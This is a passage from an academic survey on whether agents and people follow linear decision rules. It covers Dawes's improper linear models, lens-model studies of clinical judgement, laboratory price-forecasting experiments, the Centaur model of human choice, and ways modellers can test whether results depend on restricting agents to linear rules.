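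An agent that has to estimate a rule's coefficients from past cases also loses accuracy, even if calculation takes no effort, because some of what looks like a pattern will be chance. Statisticians divide the average squared error of a prediction into three parts: noise that nobody could predict, squared bias and variance. Bias is the systematic error that remains even with unlimited data, because no rule in the class fits exactly. Variance measures how much the predictions would change from one sample to another. A larger class of rules usually has less bias but more variance.

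Suppose an outcome depends on ten independent predictors, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The true weights are 0.2 for five of them and 0.4 for the other five, and the outcome includes noise with variance 1. One agent estimates all ten weights by least squares, while another estimates a single weight and applies it to every predictor. The table gives their average squared errors on new cases.

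| Past cases | Ten separate weights | One common weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.11 | 1.16 |
| 50 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| 101 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 1.10 |

The bias from using one common weight adds 0.1 to the squared error, however much data the agent has. Estimating ten separate weights from 20 cases adds more than ten times as much. The agent needs more than 101 cases before the rule with ten separate weights predicts better.

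The same reasoning applies to the choice between linear and non-linear rules. With plenty of data, each extra coefficient increases the prediction error by roughly the noise variance divided by the number of cases. Suppose an agent can fit either a straight line with two coefficients or a flexible curve with 20. In the two-point problem, the linear rule's error is nearly three times the minimum, so the curve soon predicts better. In Oppenheim and Verghese's example with evenly spread states and errors, the linear rule's error is only about 7% above the minimum, so the agent would need a few hundred cases before the curve predicted better.

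The psychologist Robyn Dawes reported evidence for simple weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Dawes called a linear model improper if its weights were not chosen to fit the data as well as possible. To build one, an expert selects the predictors and decides whether each should count for or against the outcome. The modeler then puts the predictors on a common scale and gives them equal or random weights, with the signs the expert chose.

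One of Dawes's examples was predicting how university staff would later rate graduate students. Predictions using equal weights had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual ratings. The correlation was only 0.38 on new cases for weights estimated by regression, and averaged 0.39 for random weights. Regression did better when there were more data. In a study that used personality test scores to distinguish neurotic from psychotic patients among 861 people, its correlation on new cases was 0.46, against 0.34 for equal weights and 0.30 for random ones.

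Equal weights can do well because sums of the same predictors tend to be similar even when their weights differ. In the example with ten predictors, the equally weighted sum has a correlation of 0.95 with the best weighted sum. If every pair of predictors had a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the two sums would exceed 0.99. Replacing the best weights with equal ones would then barely change how the agent ranked the cases.

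Such rules depend on someone choosing the predictors and their signs well. If the agent gave the wrong sign to one of the more important predictors in the independent case, the correlation with the best sum would fall from 0.95 to 0.70. If only one of the ten predictors mattered, the correlation would be 0.32. Equal weights also do badly when useful predictors tend to move in opposite directions. With two predictors whose true weights are 0.4 and 0.2, the correlation between the equally weighted sum and the best sum is 0.95 if the predictors are independent, but 0.57 if their correlation is −0.9.

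Dawes's method also requires the outcome to either always rise or always fall as a predictor increases, whatever the values of the other predictors. The dose of a medicine fails this condition if moderate doses help and high doses harm, and so do the two switches that control the lamp. Neither a positive nor a negative weight would make such a predictor useful across its whole range, though an expert could first replace the dose with its distance from the ideal dose.

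## Do people's judgements and forecasts follow linear rules?

Dawes found that simple weighted sums can predict outcomes well, but whether people themselves judge by weighted sums is a separate question. Psychologists have investigated it since the 1950s by giving people numerical information and fitting linear equations to their answers. Economists later did much the same with forecasts of prices.

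### Fitting an equation to a person's judgements

Suppose a psychologist reads 100 profiles, each with nine scores, and rates the intelligence of each person described. A researcher can regress the ratings on the scores, which means finding the constant and nine weights that make a linear rule fit the ratings as closely as possible. The correlation between the rule's predictions and the ratings measures how closely the psychologist's judgements follow a linear rule.

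This method belongs to the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. People can't observe the state directly, so they judge it through cues, such as test scores, which act as a lens. Researchers fit one linear equation to the judgements and another to the true state, using the same cues for both. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, describe the results with four correlations:

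- Rₛ, between the judgements and the equation fitted to them
- Rₑ, between the true state and the equation fitted to it
- G, between the predictions of the two equations
- C, between the errors that the two equations leave

The judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the judgements and the true state, is then

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

A judge who always used the best linear rule would have a G and an Rₛ of 1, and an accuracy of Rₑ. These are all correlations, so they don't measure whether a judge's ratings are consistently too high or too low.

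Karelaia and Hogarth collected results for 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgements. On average, accuracy was 0.55, G was 0.81, Rₑ was 0.79 and Rₛ was 0.80. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and also finds that judgements are fairly accurate on average.

An Rₛ of 0.80 means a linear equation accounts for 64% of the variation in a person's judgements. The remaining 36% could come from inconsistency, a non-linear rule, or cues the researchers did not record. C averaged only 0.05. It was 0.13 in tasks where people had to find or assess the cues themselves and 0.03 where the researchers supplied them. Some of the linear equation's fit is due to chance. If someone rated 50 profiles at random, an equation with eight cues would still account for about 16% of the variation on average. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens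 Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* faults earlier reviews for not correcting for problems such as measurement error, which may have biased their estimates.

The average G of 0.81 suggests that people's weights resemble the best ones but don't match them. In tasks that gave people time to learn, accuracy rose by 0.18 on average over about 100 trials. Karelaia and Hogarth found that telling people how the cues related to the state helped them improve, but found no evidence that telling them the correct answer after each judgement did. Agents in linear-rule models usually have to learn from results alone, so this counts against the assumption that they end up with the best weights.

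### Equations that predict better than the people they copy

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether an equation fitted to a person's judgements could be more accurate than the person. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used 11 scores from a personality test to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear equation to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' real diagnoses, then compared the ratings and the equations' predictions with those diagnoses.

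For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the equation was more accurate than the psychologist's own judgements. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the equations and 0.28 for the psychologists. The best psychologist reached 0.39 and the best equation 0.43. When Goldberg fitted the equations to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

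The lens model formula explains why. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The linear part therefore contributed about 0.24 to accuracy and the non-linear part about 0.05. An equation applies its weights consistently, which raises the linear part to 0.31, but it loses the non-linear part. The psychologists had some useful non-linear insight, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy slightly more than that insight raised it.

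Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removes most of the inconsistency. The average rating correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and an equation fitted to it did slightly worse, at 0.33. So the equations' success doesn't show that the psychologists were thinking linearly. If they had been, an equation would have matched their average rating almost perfectly and been just as accurate.

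Goldberg also describes a 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, in which people learned to judge objects by size, shape and colour. The correct answers depended on combinations of these features, so no linear rule could be exactly right. After training, one participant's judgements correlated 0.84 with the correct answers. When a linear equation was fitted to those judgements, the equation's predictions correlated 0.89 with the correct answers.

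### Different rules, similar equations

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, warned against treating a fitted equation as a description of thought. The word "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so the formula is correct but does not fully describe either. Similarly, an equation can predict a person's judgements without showing how the person reached them. For positive scores X and Y, the equations J = X + Y and J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY) always give the same answer by different steps.

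Rules that give different answers can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose a judge rates job candidates using their marks on two tests, each marked from 1 to 5, and all 25 combinations are equally common. The table shows how well the best linear equation fits six rules the judge might follow.

| The judge's rule | Rating for marks of 5 and 1 | Rating for marks of 3 and 3 | Correlation with the best linear equation |
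|---|---|---|---|
| Average the marks | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Rank by the first test, using the second only to break ties | 21st from the bottom | 13th from the bottom | 1.00 |
| Multiply the marks | 5 | 9 | 0.95 |
| Take the lower mark | 1 | 3 | 0.86 |
| Accept (1) only if both marks are at least 3, otherwise reject (0) | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Start from 5 and subtract the gap between the marks | 1 | 5 | 0.00 |

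The judge who breaks ties never weighs one test against the other, yet 5 × the first mark + the second mark − 5 gives exactly the same ranking. The next three rules are non-linear, but a higher mark never lowers the rating, and a linear equation captures much of any pattern like that. It fails completely only for the last rule, where a higher mark can either help or hurt. Real cues often rise and fall together, which makes the rules even harder to distinguish. If every candidate had equal marks on the two tests, the average and the lower mark would be identical.

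Inconsistency makes the two rules even harder to tell apart. If the judge who multiplies the marks rated the same candidates twice, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.8, the linear equation's correlation with the ratings would be about 0.85, compared with 0.89 for an equally inconsistent judge who averages the marks. The correlation alone would not be enough to separate the two judges, but a researcher could do so by adding the product of the marks to the equation, or by choosing candidates for whom the rules give different results, such as one with marks of 5 and 1.

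In Hoffman's data, two judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues and repeated the task several days later. A linear equation fitted the first judge's ratings as well as that judge's inconsistency allowed. For the second judge, it left about 18% of the consistent variation unexplained. Hoffman also asked both judges to divide 100 points among the cues by importance. The second judge's points agreed closely with the fitted weights, while the first judge's differed more, even though the first judge's ratings were almost perfectly linear.

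In another of Hoffman's examples, a psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and described an elaborate method in which some scores mattered only in pairs and most mattered only when they were extreme. Hoffman built a non-linear model from this description. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.88, compared with 0.91 for a linear equation. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but admitted that a sample of one could not establish this. The psychologist may also have followed a complex rule that Hoffman's model did not capture.

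### Forecasting prices in the laboratory

Learning-to-forecast experiments address this question in a setting closer to economic models. In the experiments Hommes (2011) describes in *The heterogeneous expectations hypothesis*, participants only forecast prices, and a computer makes the best trades given their forecasts. Researchers can therefore study expectations separately from how well people trade. Participants see past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the equation that sets the price or anyone else's forecasts.

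Anufriev and Hommes (2012), in *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments*, analysed 20 such markets. Six people in each market acted as advisers to pension funds and forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. In the basic version, the price followed the asset-price equation described earlier, with a small shock added:

price now = (average forecast of next period's price + 3 + a small shock) / 1.05,

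where 3 is the average dividend and the interest rate is 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is about 60, which is the asset's fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 70, the price is about 69.5. The feedback is positive because higher forecasts raise the price, and they very nearly fulfil themselves. In the crop market described earlier, the feedback was negative.

Participants earned up to 50 cents per period, and their earnings fell as their squared error grew. They knew the dividend and the interest rate, so they could have calculated the fundamental value as 3/0.05 = 60. But they did not learn to forecast it, and prices behaved very differently even in markets with identical settings. The price moved slowly towards 60 in some markets, while in others it kept rising and falling or made large swings that gradually shrank. When participants could enter forecasts of up to 1,000 instead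 of 100, markets usually had a long bubble followed by a crash.

In 14 of these markets, researchers had fitted an equation to each person's last 40 forecasts:

forecast = constant + b × last price + c × last change in price + d × own previous forecast.

This equation described 63 of the 84 participants, or 75%, and usually accounted for more than 80% of the variation in their forecasts. That level is fairly easy to reach, because a sensible forecast is rarely far from the last price. If prices were spread evenly over a range of 10, the equation would also account for more than 80% of the variation in forecasts made by adding a random number between −2 and 2 to the last price.

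The weights varied between people, and several simple rules were common. The table shows each rule's forecast when the last two prices were 60 and then 62, and the person's previous forecast was 61.

| Rule | Forecast | Price if everyone uses the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last price | 62 | Slowly approaches 60 |
| Move halfway from the previous forecast to the last price | 61.5 | Slowly approaches 60 |
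| Add 0.4 times the last change to the last price | 62.8 | Approaches 60 |
| Add 1.3 times the last change to the last price | 64.6 | Swings more and more widely |
| Add the last change to the midpoint of 60 and the last price | 63 | Swings less and less widely |

Although the participants could not communicate, their forecasts soon became very similar within each market. Under positive feedback, people earn more when their forecasts agree. In a market where the price has risen to 66, someone who forecasts the fundamental value of 60 earns only 13 cents. One participant forecast 60 in each of the first four periods, found that the others expected lower prices, and then began to follow the trend.

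Other participants also changed rules. In a market that kept rising and falling, one used the last price as their forecast for 24 periods. They then began to extrapolate the trend, but went back to forecasting the last price whenever a reversal seemed likely. Each rule is linear, but switching between them makes the forecasts nonlinear, because the weight on the last price change depends on what has happened recently.

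Anufriev and Hommes built a model of this switching. It scores each rule by its squared forecasting errors, with recent errors counting most. In each period, some people reconsider their rule and choose by the logit formula described earlier. For example, with a precision parameter of 0.4 and no weight on older errors, about 77% of those who reconsider choose a rule whose latest squared error is 1 over one whose latest squared error is 4. If only a tenth of people reconsider, the better rule's share rises from 50% to about 53%.

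The switching model can explain why identical markets behave differently. If many people happen to begin with a cautious rule, prices are stable and cautious rules forecast well, whereas prices swing and trend-following does better if many begin by following trends. With only three free parameters, the model predicted prices better than rational expectations or any single forecasting rule, including in periods that Anufriev and Hommes had not used to fit it.

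*Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024), which compares theories of learning using 18 forecasting experiments, notes that participants widely follow the adaptive rule, which adjusts each forecast by a constant fraction of the last error. Outside the laboratory, Hommes cites Chavas's estimate that 47% of US beef producers behaved as if they expected the last price to continue, 35% as if they had fitted a simple linear equation to past prices, and 18% as if they had rational expectations.

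### How much do simple models miss?

A linear equation may fit well and still leave out patterns that a better model could predict. Researchers can find out how much is missing by comparing simple models with very flexible ones trained on a lot of data. If the flexible model predicts new choices better, the simple model has left out something systematic.

Peterson and colleagues (2021) studied choices between gambles in *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*. Linear rules are at a disadvantage here because they leave out the interaction between the prize and the chance of winning it. Raising a prize by $10 adds $1 to the average payoff if the chance of winning is 10%, and $9 if it is 90%. Economists therefore use models that multiply some function of the prize by some function of the probability.

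Peterson and colleagues collected choices for about 10,000 pairs of gambles and trained neural networks on them. Some networks could learn any pattern, and others had to follow the form of a particular theory. Even the best versions of the classic theories predicted choices less accurately than the unrestricted network. Much of the difference arose because people evaluated a prize or a probability differently depending on the other outcomes on offer. Peterson and colleagues captured most of the difference with a model that switches between a few simple ways of evaluating gambles, much as the forecasters switched between simple rules.

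Binz, Akata and colleagues extended the comparison to many kinds of task in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices, and called the result Centaur. For participants whose data was not used in training, Centaur predicted choices better than the leading specialised model in all but one of the experiments they compared. The experiments included choices between gambles and judgements from several cues.

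Binz and colleagues scored each model by the probability it gave to the choices people actually made. They reported that this was typically about 64% for Centaur and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur also had access to each participant's earlier choices in the experiment, so some of its advantage may have come from learning individual habits. The gap shows that models psychologists had refined over many years missed regular patterns in behaviour. It doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by restricting models to linear rules, because some of the specialised models were not linear.

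Most critics of Centaur accept that it predicts well but doubt that it works like a mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought and could be fitted to almost any data, including data that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether Centaur's results reflect human cognition or patterns particular to its training data. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) points to a basic weakness in how Centaur understands instructions. Jeffery Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed greatly from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

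*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicts a person's next choice well when it is given the earlier ones, but differs systematically from people when it has to produce a whole series of choices by itself. Binz and colleagues had found realistic behaviour in three tests of this kind, so its success seems to depend on the task. Economists who simulate markets need agents that can produce such a series, because they have no record of real choices to give the model at each step.

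### Responses that are too weak

People may use rules of the right form but with the wrong weights. Enke, Graeber, Oprea and Yang (2024), in *Behavioral Attenuation*, ran more than 30 experiments on decisions such as saving, searching, forecasting and choosing how hard to work. In each, they varied a number that should affect the decision, such as an interest rate or a wage, and measured how strongly people responded. They also asked participants how sure they were that their decision was good.

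In 93% of the experiments, people who were less sure responded less to the change. When the problem had a correct answer, the average response was always too weak. A plausible explanation is that people who find a problem hard stay near some intermediate answer and adjust it only partly to the numbers.

A person can respond weakly to changes in probability and still follow a linear rule. Suppose someone would pay $26 for a ticket with a 10% chance of winning $100, and 60 cents more for each additional percentage point, up to $74 for a 90% chance. A linear equation fits these prices perfectly, but it also implies a price of $20 for a ticket that can never win and $80 for one that always wins. Almost everyone would price those two tickets correctly, because they are easy. The full rule is therefore steep near the ends and flatter in between, and a researcher who tested only chances from 10%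 to 90% would not notice.

How strongly people respond also depends on how sure they feel, so a fixed weight can't describe their response. Compte and Postlewaite suggest treating this feeling as a separate observation, which would help if the weight on the other observations could vary with it.

### Prediction and description

Linear rules often predict behaviour well when each cue points in a constant direction and conditions stay within a familiar range. Hoffman's and Goldberg's judges and most of the laboratory forecasters fit this description. Predictions are less reliable when people switch rules, or when the value of one piece of information depends on another, as it does with gambles. They are also less reliable after the environment changes, which is often what an economist wants to study. In models where agents choose the best linear rule, the weights adjust fully to the new conditions,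 but the evidence on attenuation suggests that people adjust too little. In the auction experiments, too, many students added a constant to their costs, but it was far too small.

The evidence that people think in terms of weighted sums is much weaker. It is strongest for very simple rules, such as repeating the last price. Someone whose forecast equals the last price every period is probably repeating it, because the rule has no weights that a researcher could adjust to fit the data. An equation with nine fitted weights tells us much less about how someone thinks, since many different ways of thinking could produce almost the same ratings. The experiments on learning in networks are similarly limited because they compared only a few possible rules.

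How much this matters depends on the model's purpose. Compte and Postlewaite need agents who respond to roughly the right features of their environment, and a linear rule can represent such agents even if nobody calculates a weighted sum. But Rubinstein asks for the procedure people use to choose, which a good linear fit does not supply.

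## How can a modeller tell whether a result depends on the restriction?

Some conclusions from a linear-rule model hold only because the agents' rules are linear. A modeller can check for this in four ways: by giving the agents one more parameter, by letting one agent use any rule, by changing the environment, and by comparing how well the rules fit real behaviour with how well they would fit arbitrary behaviour.

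### Adding one parameter

The simplest check is to enlarge the rule class slightly and solve the model again. In the uniform example with four bidders who each subtract a constant, a first-price auction raises less than a second-price one. If the bidders know the common part of the value and can choose a weight on their personal part x as well as a constant, the two auctions raise the same revenue, because bidders can then use the unrestricted equilibrium bid of 0.75x. If they have no idea how high the common part is, the extra weight doesn't help them and the revenue difference remains. The revenue result therefore depends on the restriction only when bidders know the common part.

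Enlarging the class of rules can also remove an equilibrium, as in a version of the buyer and seller model by Compte and Postlewaite. For long periods the seller enjoys the work and makes full effort whatever the buyer does. At other times effort is costly, and the seller makes none if the buyer never buys. Suppose a purchase is worth 1 to the buyer with full effort and −1 without it. A buyer who can only buy always or never will never buy unless the seller enjoys the work more than half the time.

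The modeller can then add the rule of buying until upset, with the earlier values q = 0.5 and λ = 0.1. If full effort always satisfies the buyer and no effort does so half the time, the buyer buys in every good period and in 29% of the others. The rule beats never buying if more than 22% of periods are good. With λ = 0.01, an upset buyer stays away for longer, and the threshold falls to about 4%. A conclusion that trade breaks down when good periods are rare would therefore depend heavily on which rules the buyer can use.

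The choice of parameter also matters, because a result that holds after one parameter is added may fail after a different one is added. In the example of the lamp and two switches, adding the square of each switch's position would change nothing, because the square is always 1, but adding the product of the two positions would remove every error.

Compte and Postlewaite also suggest working in the opposite direction, by taking a result from a standard model and checking whether it still holds when agents are less sophisticated. In their estimation problem, less sophisticated agents are still cautious about overshooting, but they no longer move their estimates towards the average state.

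### Letting one agent use any rule

The modeller can instead keep the equilibrium found within the class, let one agent switch to any rule inside or outside the class, and measure how much that agent gains. If no agent could gain more than some small amount ε, the rules form an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium. An ordinary equilibrium is the case where ε is zero.

In the four-bidder auction, a single bidder who knew the common part and could use any rule would gain only about 3%, so constant shading is an ε-equilibrium with an ε of about 0.002. In the offshore oil example, where no multiplicative rule is an exact equilibrium, ε is about $1.3 million per lease, or over 40% of the expected profit.

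A small ε means that agents have little reason to abandon their rules, but the model's predictions may still be substantially wrong. If all four bidders switched to the unrestricted equilibrium, revenue would be 9% higher. Bidders with low values lose very little by being too cautious, but their caution lets everyone else shade their bids more, which lowers the seller's revenue. The check can miss even larger effects when agents need to change their rules together. In Witsenhausen's problem, neither controller can gain by abandoning the best linear rules alone, but together they could reduce their loss by more than four-fifths.

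### When no equilibrium exists

Both checks so far assume that an equilibrium exists. Bowling and Veloso (2004), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, showed that limits on agents' rules can leave a game without one. They studied programs that learn to play against each other, which cannot settle down if there is no equilibrium.

A simple example is rock-paper-scissors. With no restrictions, each player chooses each move a third of the time in equilibrium. If players can't randomise, there is no equilibrium, because in each of the nine possible pairs of moves at least one player would gain by switching.

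The class of non-random rules contains "always rock" and "always paper" but no mixture of the two. A convex class has no such gaps, because it contains every average of any two of its rules. Bowling and Veloso show that convex classes guarantee an equilibrium in games with a single situation. Suppose one player has to choose paper half the time but can divide the other half freely between rock and scissors. In equilibrium, they choose rock a third of the time and scissors a sixth of the time. The opponent chooses paper a third of the time and scissors the rest, and wins an average of 1/6 per round.

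Convexity does not guarantee an equilibrium when the game moves between several situations. Bowling and Veloso construct a game in which one player's choice of left or right almost always decides which of two further games comes next. Each player must use the same probabilities in every situation, as they might if they couldn't tell the situations apart. The player who chooses between left and right always does best by picking one side for certain. But whichever options the two players pick for certain, one of them would gain by switching, so there is no equilibrium.

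In that game, left and right can be equally good while every mixture of them is worse. If every average of two best replies is also a best reply, and the classes are convex, there is an equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso used this principle to find conditions that guarantee one:

| Type of game | Condition on the rules |
|---|---|
| Players' actions do not affect which situation comes next | Each player's class is convex |
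| One player alone affects what comes next | That player can adjust their choices separately in each situation, and all classes are convex |
| Any player may affect what comes next | Every player can adjust their choices separately in each situation, and all classes are convex |
| All players receive the same payoffs | None |

The second and third conditions apply when players give less weight to later payoffs. All four also require the rule classes to be closed, a technical property that most simple classes have.

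The same difficulty explains why one of Compte and Postlewaite's auctions had no equilibrium in which each bidder always subtracts the same constant. When the bidders randomise in equilibrium, subtracting 0.13 or 0.47 is about equally profitable, but subtracting the average of the two, 0.30, earns less than either. Agents who choose a linear rule once and suffer a squared loss do not face this problem, because the average of two equally good sets of coefficients is then at least as good as either.

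### When a restriction helps the restricted player

If everyone else's rules stay the same, an agent can never gain by having fewer rules to choose from. But other agents may respond to the restriction, and their response can leave the restricted agent better off.

Bowling and Veloso's example is a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to attend the same concert, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each gets 2 from going together to their favourite, 1 from going together to the other concert, and 0 from going separately. There are three equilibria: both choose Bach, both choose Stravinsky, or each chooses their own favourite two-thirds of the time. The Bach lover's average payoffs in these equilibria are 2, 1 and 2/3. If the Bach lover can only choose Bach, the other person's best reply is to choose Bach too, and the Bach lover gets 2 for certain.

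The restriction works as a commitment, much as coarse rules do in Heller and Winter's model. Coarse rules help in that model only if opponents can see them, but if a player cannot escape the restriction, opponents only need to learn how the player behaves. In one of Bowling and Veloso's experiments, a program learning to play rock-paper-scissors adapted to its opponent's restriction without being told about it.

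A commitment cannot help in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, or when everyone has the same payoff. Bowling and Veloso tested learning programs in a game where two players divide regiments between two battlefields. Normally the player with four regiments wins an average of about 1.6 points per game against a player with three. When the stronger player had to place two regiments at random, that advantage disappeared. But the programs learned their equilibrium strategies several times faster, which is one reason to restrict a learner's rules even when doing so lowers its payoff.

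Restricting everyone can also benefit everyone on one side of a market. The four bidders average 0.0625 each when they all subtract a constant, but 0.05 when they can all use any rule and know the common part. A modeller who finds that restricted agents do well should therefore check whether their rules are good or whether they benefit from their rivals' restrictions.

### Changing the environment or the policy

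Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economists could not predict the effects of a new policy simply by extending relationships found in past data, because those relationships partly reflect people's decision rules, which may change with the policy. For a model with linear rules, this argument, known as the Lucas critique, raises the questions of whether the policy would change the coefficients and whether the best rule would still be linear.

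Consider a household with quadratic utility that expects to live indefinitely, earns 5% interest and wants to keep its consumption steady. If a fraction ρ of any unexpected change in income carries over to the next year, the household spends 0.05/(1.05 − ρ) of the change at once. With ρ = 0.9, it spends a third. If the government makes a one-off payment of $1,000, nothing carries over, so ρ is 0 and the household spends only about $48 at once. An economist who had observed the household spending a third of earlier changes might predict $333 instead. The household's rule is linear in both cases, but it puts a much smaller weight on the one-off payment.

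Other policies change the form of the rule. Suppose next year's income will be either 0.3 higher or 0.3 lower than this year's, with equal probability. Expected income next year then equals this year's income, and a household with quadratic utility follows a linear rule. Now suppose the government promises to top up any income below 0.8. When this year's income is below 0.5, the forecast of next year's income no longer changes with it. The forecast rises by half a unit for each extra unit of income between 0.5 and 1.1, and one for one above that. A full maximiser's spending rule bends at the same points, while a household restricted to linear rules can only look for the best straight line.

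These examples suggest that, after the same reform, agents might keep their old coefficients, choose new ones, or replace the linear rule altogether. In Compte and Postlewaite's two-tier model, the class of rules changes slowly, so the natural prediction is that agents will choose new coefficients over the next few years and be more likely to adopt a new form of rule later. The evidence that people respond too weakly to changes suggests that even the coefficients may not adjust fully at first. People who learned through long practice to behave as if they had maximised may also need time to relearn this under new conditions.

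### Comparing fit with flexibility

A class of rules may fit people's behaviour because it captures something about them, or because it could fit almost any behaviour. Economists have developed two measures to distinguish these explanations.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed completeness, the share of the predictable variation in behaviour that a model captures:

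completeness = (error of a simple benchmark − error of the model) / (error of the benchmark − lowest achievable error)

They applied it to 8,906 valuations of gambles by 179 students in Zurich. Each student stated the certain amount they considered as good as each gamble. The simple benchmark, which predicts that people value a gamble at its average payoff, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Even a table of the average answer for each gamble had an error of 65.58, because students valued the same gamble differently. Prospect theory, in which people distort both prizes and probabilities, had an error of 67.38. It therefore achieved 36.43 of the possible 38.23 reduction in error, a completeness of 95%. Expected utility, in which people distort only the prizes, reached 11%.

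The other measure is restrictiveness. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) calculate it by fitting a model to artificial data. They generated 100 random sets of valuations in which better prizes or better odds never made a gamble less valuable. They then fitted prospect theory to each set and divided its error by the benchmark's. A ratio of 0 would mean that the model could fit anything, and 1 that it did no better than the benchmark. The average was 0.29, so prospect theory fitted even random valuations quite well, which makes its 95% completeness less impressive. A version that distorts only probabilities had a completeness of 91% on the gambles over gains and a restrictiveness of 0.49, so it predicted nearly as well while excluding much more.

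Liang (2025) explains in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that adding a parameter to a model raises its completeness and lowers its restrictiveness, so a researcher has to decide whether the gain is worth the loss. These two measures can guide a modeller enlarging a class of linear rules one parameter at a time.

The measured restrictiveness of a rule depends on what artificial data the researcher considers possible. Suppose an observation has five equally spaced levels, and a researcher draws a response to each at random between 0 and 1. On average, the best straight line leaves 75% of the squared error that the best constant leaves, so linear rules have a restrictiveness of 0.75. If the researcher first sorts the responses so that they rise with the observation, the figure is only 0.10. A good linear fit is therefore weak evidence for a linear rule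 if everyone already expected responses to rise. The same problem applies to Goldberg's and Hoffman's equations when ratings tend to rise or fall steadily with each score.

Both measures also score the model using the coefficients that best fit the data. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) instead drew coefficients from the range found in earlier studies. With these coefficients, prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness for gambles over gains, but predicted worse than the average-payoff benchmark for losses. This matters for linear-rule models because they usually predict the rule's coefficients as well as its form. In Shachat's auction experiment, a rule that added a constant to cost described some students' prices well, but the constant was far smaller than the theory predicted.

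A model can also fit one outcome well and another poorly. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) fitted three standard models of consumer choice to simulated markets. The two more flexible models predicted market shares better, but they estimated no more accurately how demand would respond to prices, which regulators often need to know.

### Predicting behaviour in new settings

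A restrictive model may do better when conditions change, because it has less freedom to learn details that matter only in the original data. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested this with valuations of gambles from 44 groups of people. It compared expected utility and prospect theory with two flexible machine-learning methods, including random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

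Both flexible methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups when fitted and tested on the same group. The advantage was small, with prospect theory's error averaging 1.06 times the random forest's. Each method was then fitted to one group and used to predict another, and its error was divided by the lowest error any method achieved when fitted to the new group. In the worst 5% of cases, this ratio was at least 2.62 for prospect theory and at least 6.42 for the random forest.

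The flexible methods did worse mainly because the groups had faced different gambles. When Andrews and colleagues compared only groups that had valued the same gambles, all the methods transferred about equally well. Prospect theory's advantage was in predicting how people would value gambles with unfamiliar prizes and probabilities. The gap also narrowed when the methods were fitted to data from three groups instead of one.

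Linear rules may still transfer poorly. Prospect theory has a structure suited to gambles, whereas a straight line fitted to chances between 10% and 90% can imply that people would pay $20 for a ticket that never wins. The results also do not apply directly to new policies, because Andrews and colleagues treat the groups as random draws from one larger population, and a reform may create conditions unlike any in the data. They suggest that researchers could apply the same method to policies by collecting many pairs of data sets from before and after earlier reforms.

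### Do similar models support one another?

Modellers often defend a result from a simplified model by pointing out that other models reach it too. The biologist Richard Levins gave the classic argument for this in 1966. Every model contains false assumptions, but if models with different false assumptions agree, the result probably doesn't come from any one of those assumptions. Levins described the truth as lying at "the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call the method robustness analysis. *Grounds for trust* (2019) sets out a later version by Michael Weisberg, in which a result shared by sufficiently varied models is very likely to hold in the real world.

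In 2010 the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni argued that economists test a result's robustness when they replace one assumption made for tractability with another and derive the same result. The models share a core, such as a causal claim. If the result still follows after several such changes, there is more reason to think that it comes from the core.

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued in 2011 that robustness analysis can suggest possible causes but cannot confirm them, because economic models are seldom independent enough. Models that share a false assumption may agree because of it, and modellers rarely manage to replace all such assumptions. But *A crack in the track of the Hubble Constant* (2022) points out that models of the same thing presumably need to share some core assumptions to be comparable. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober had raised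 a related objection to robustness analysis in 1993. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024) explains their argument that agreement among models is reliable only if we know that one of them is true, which is not the case for the models Levins called "lies".

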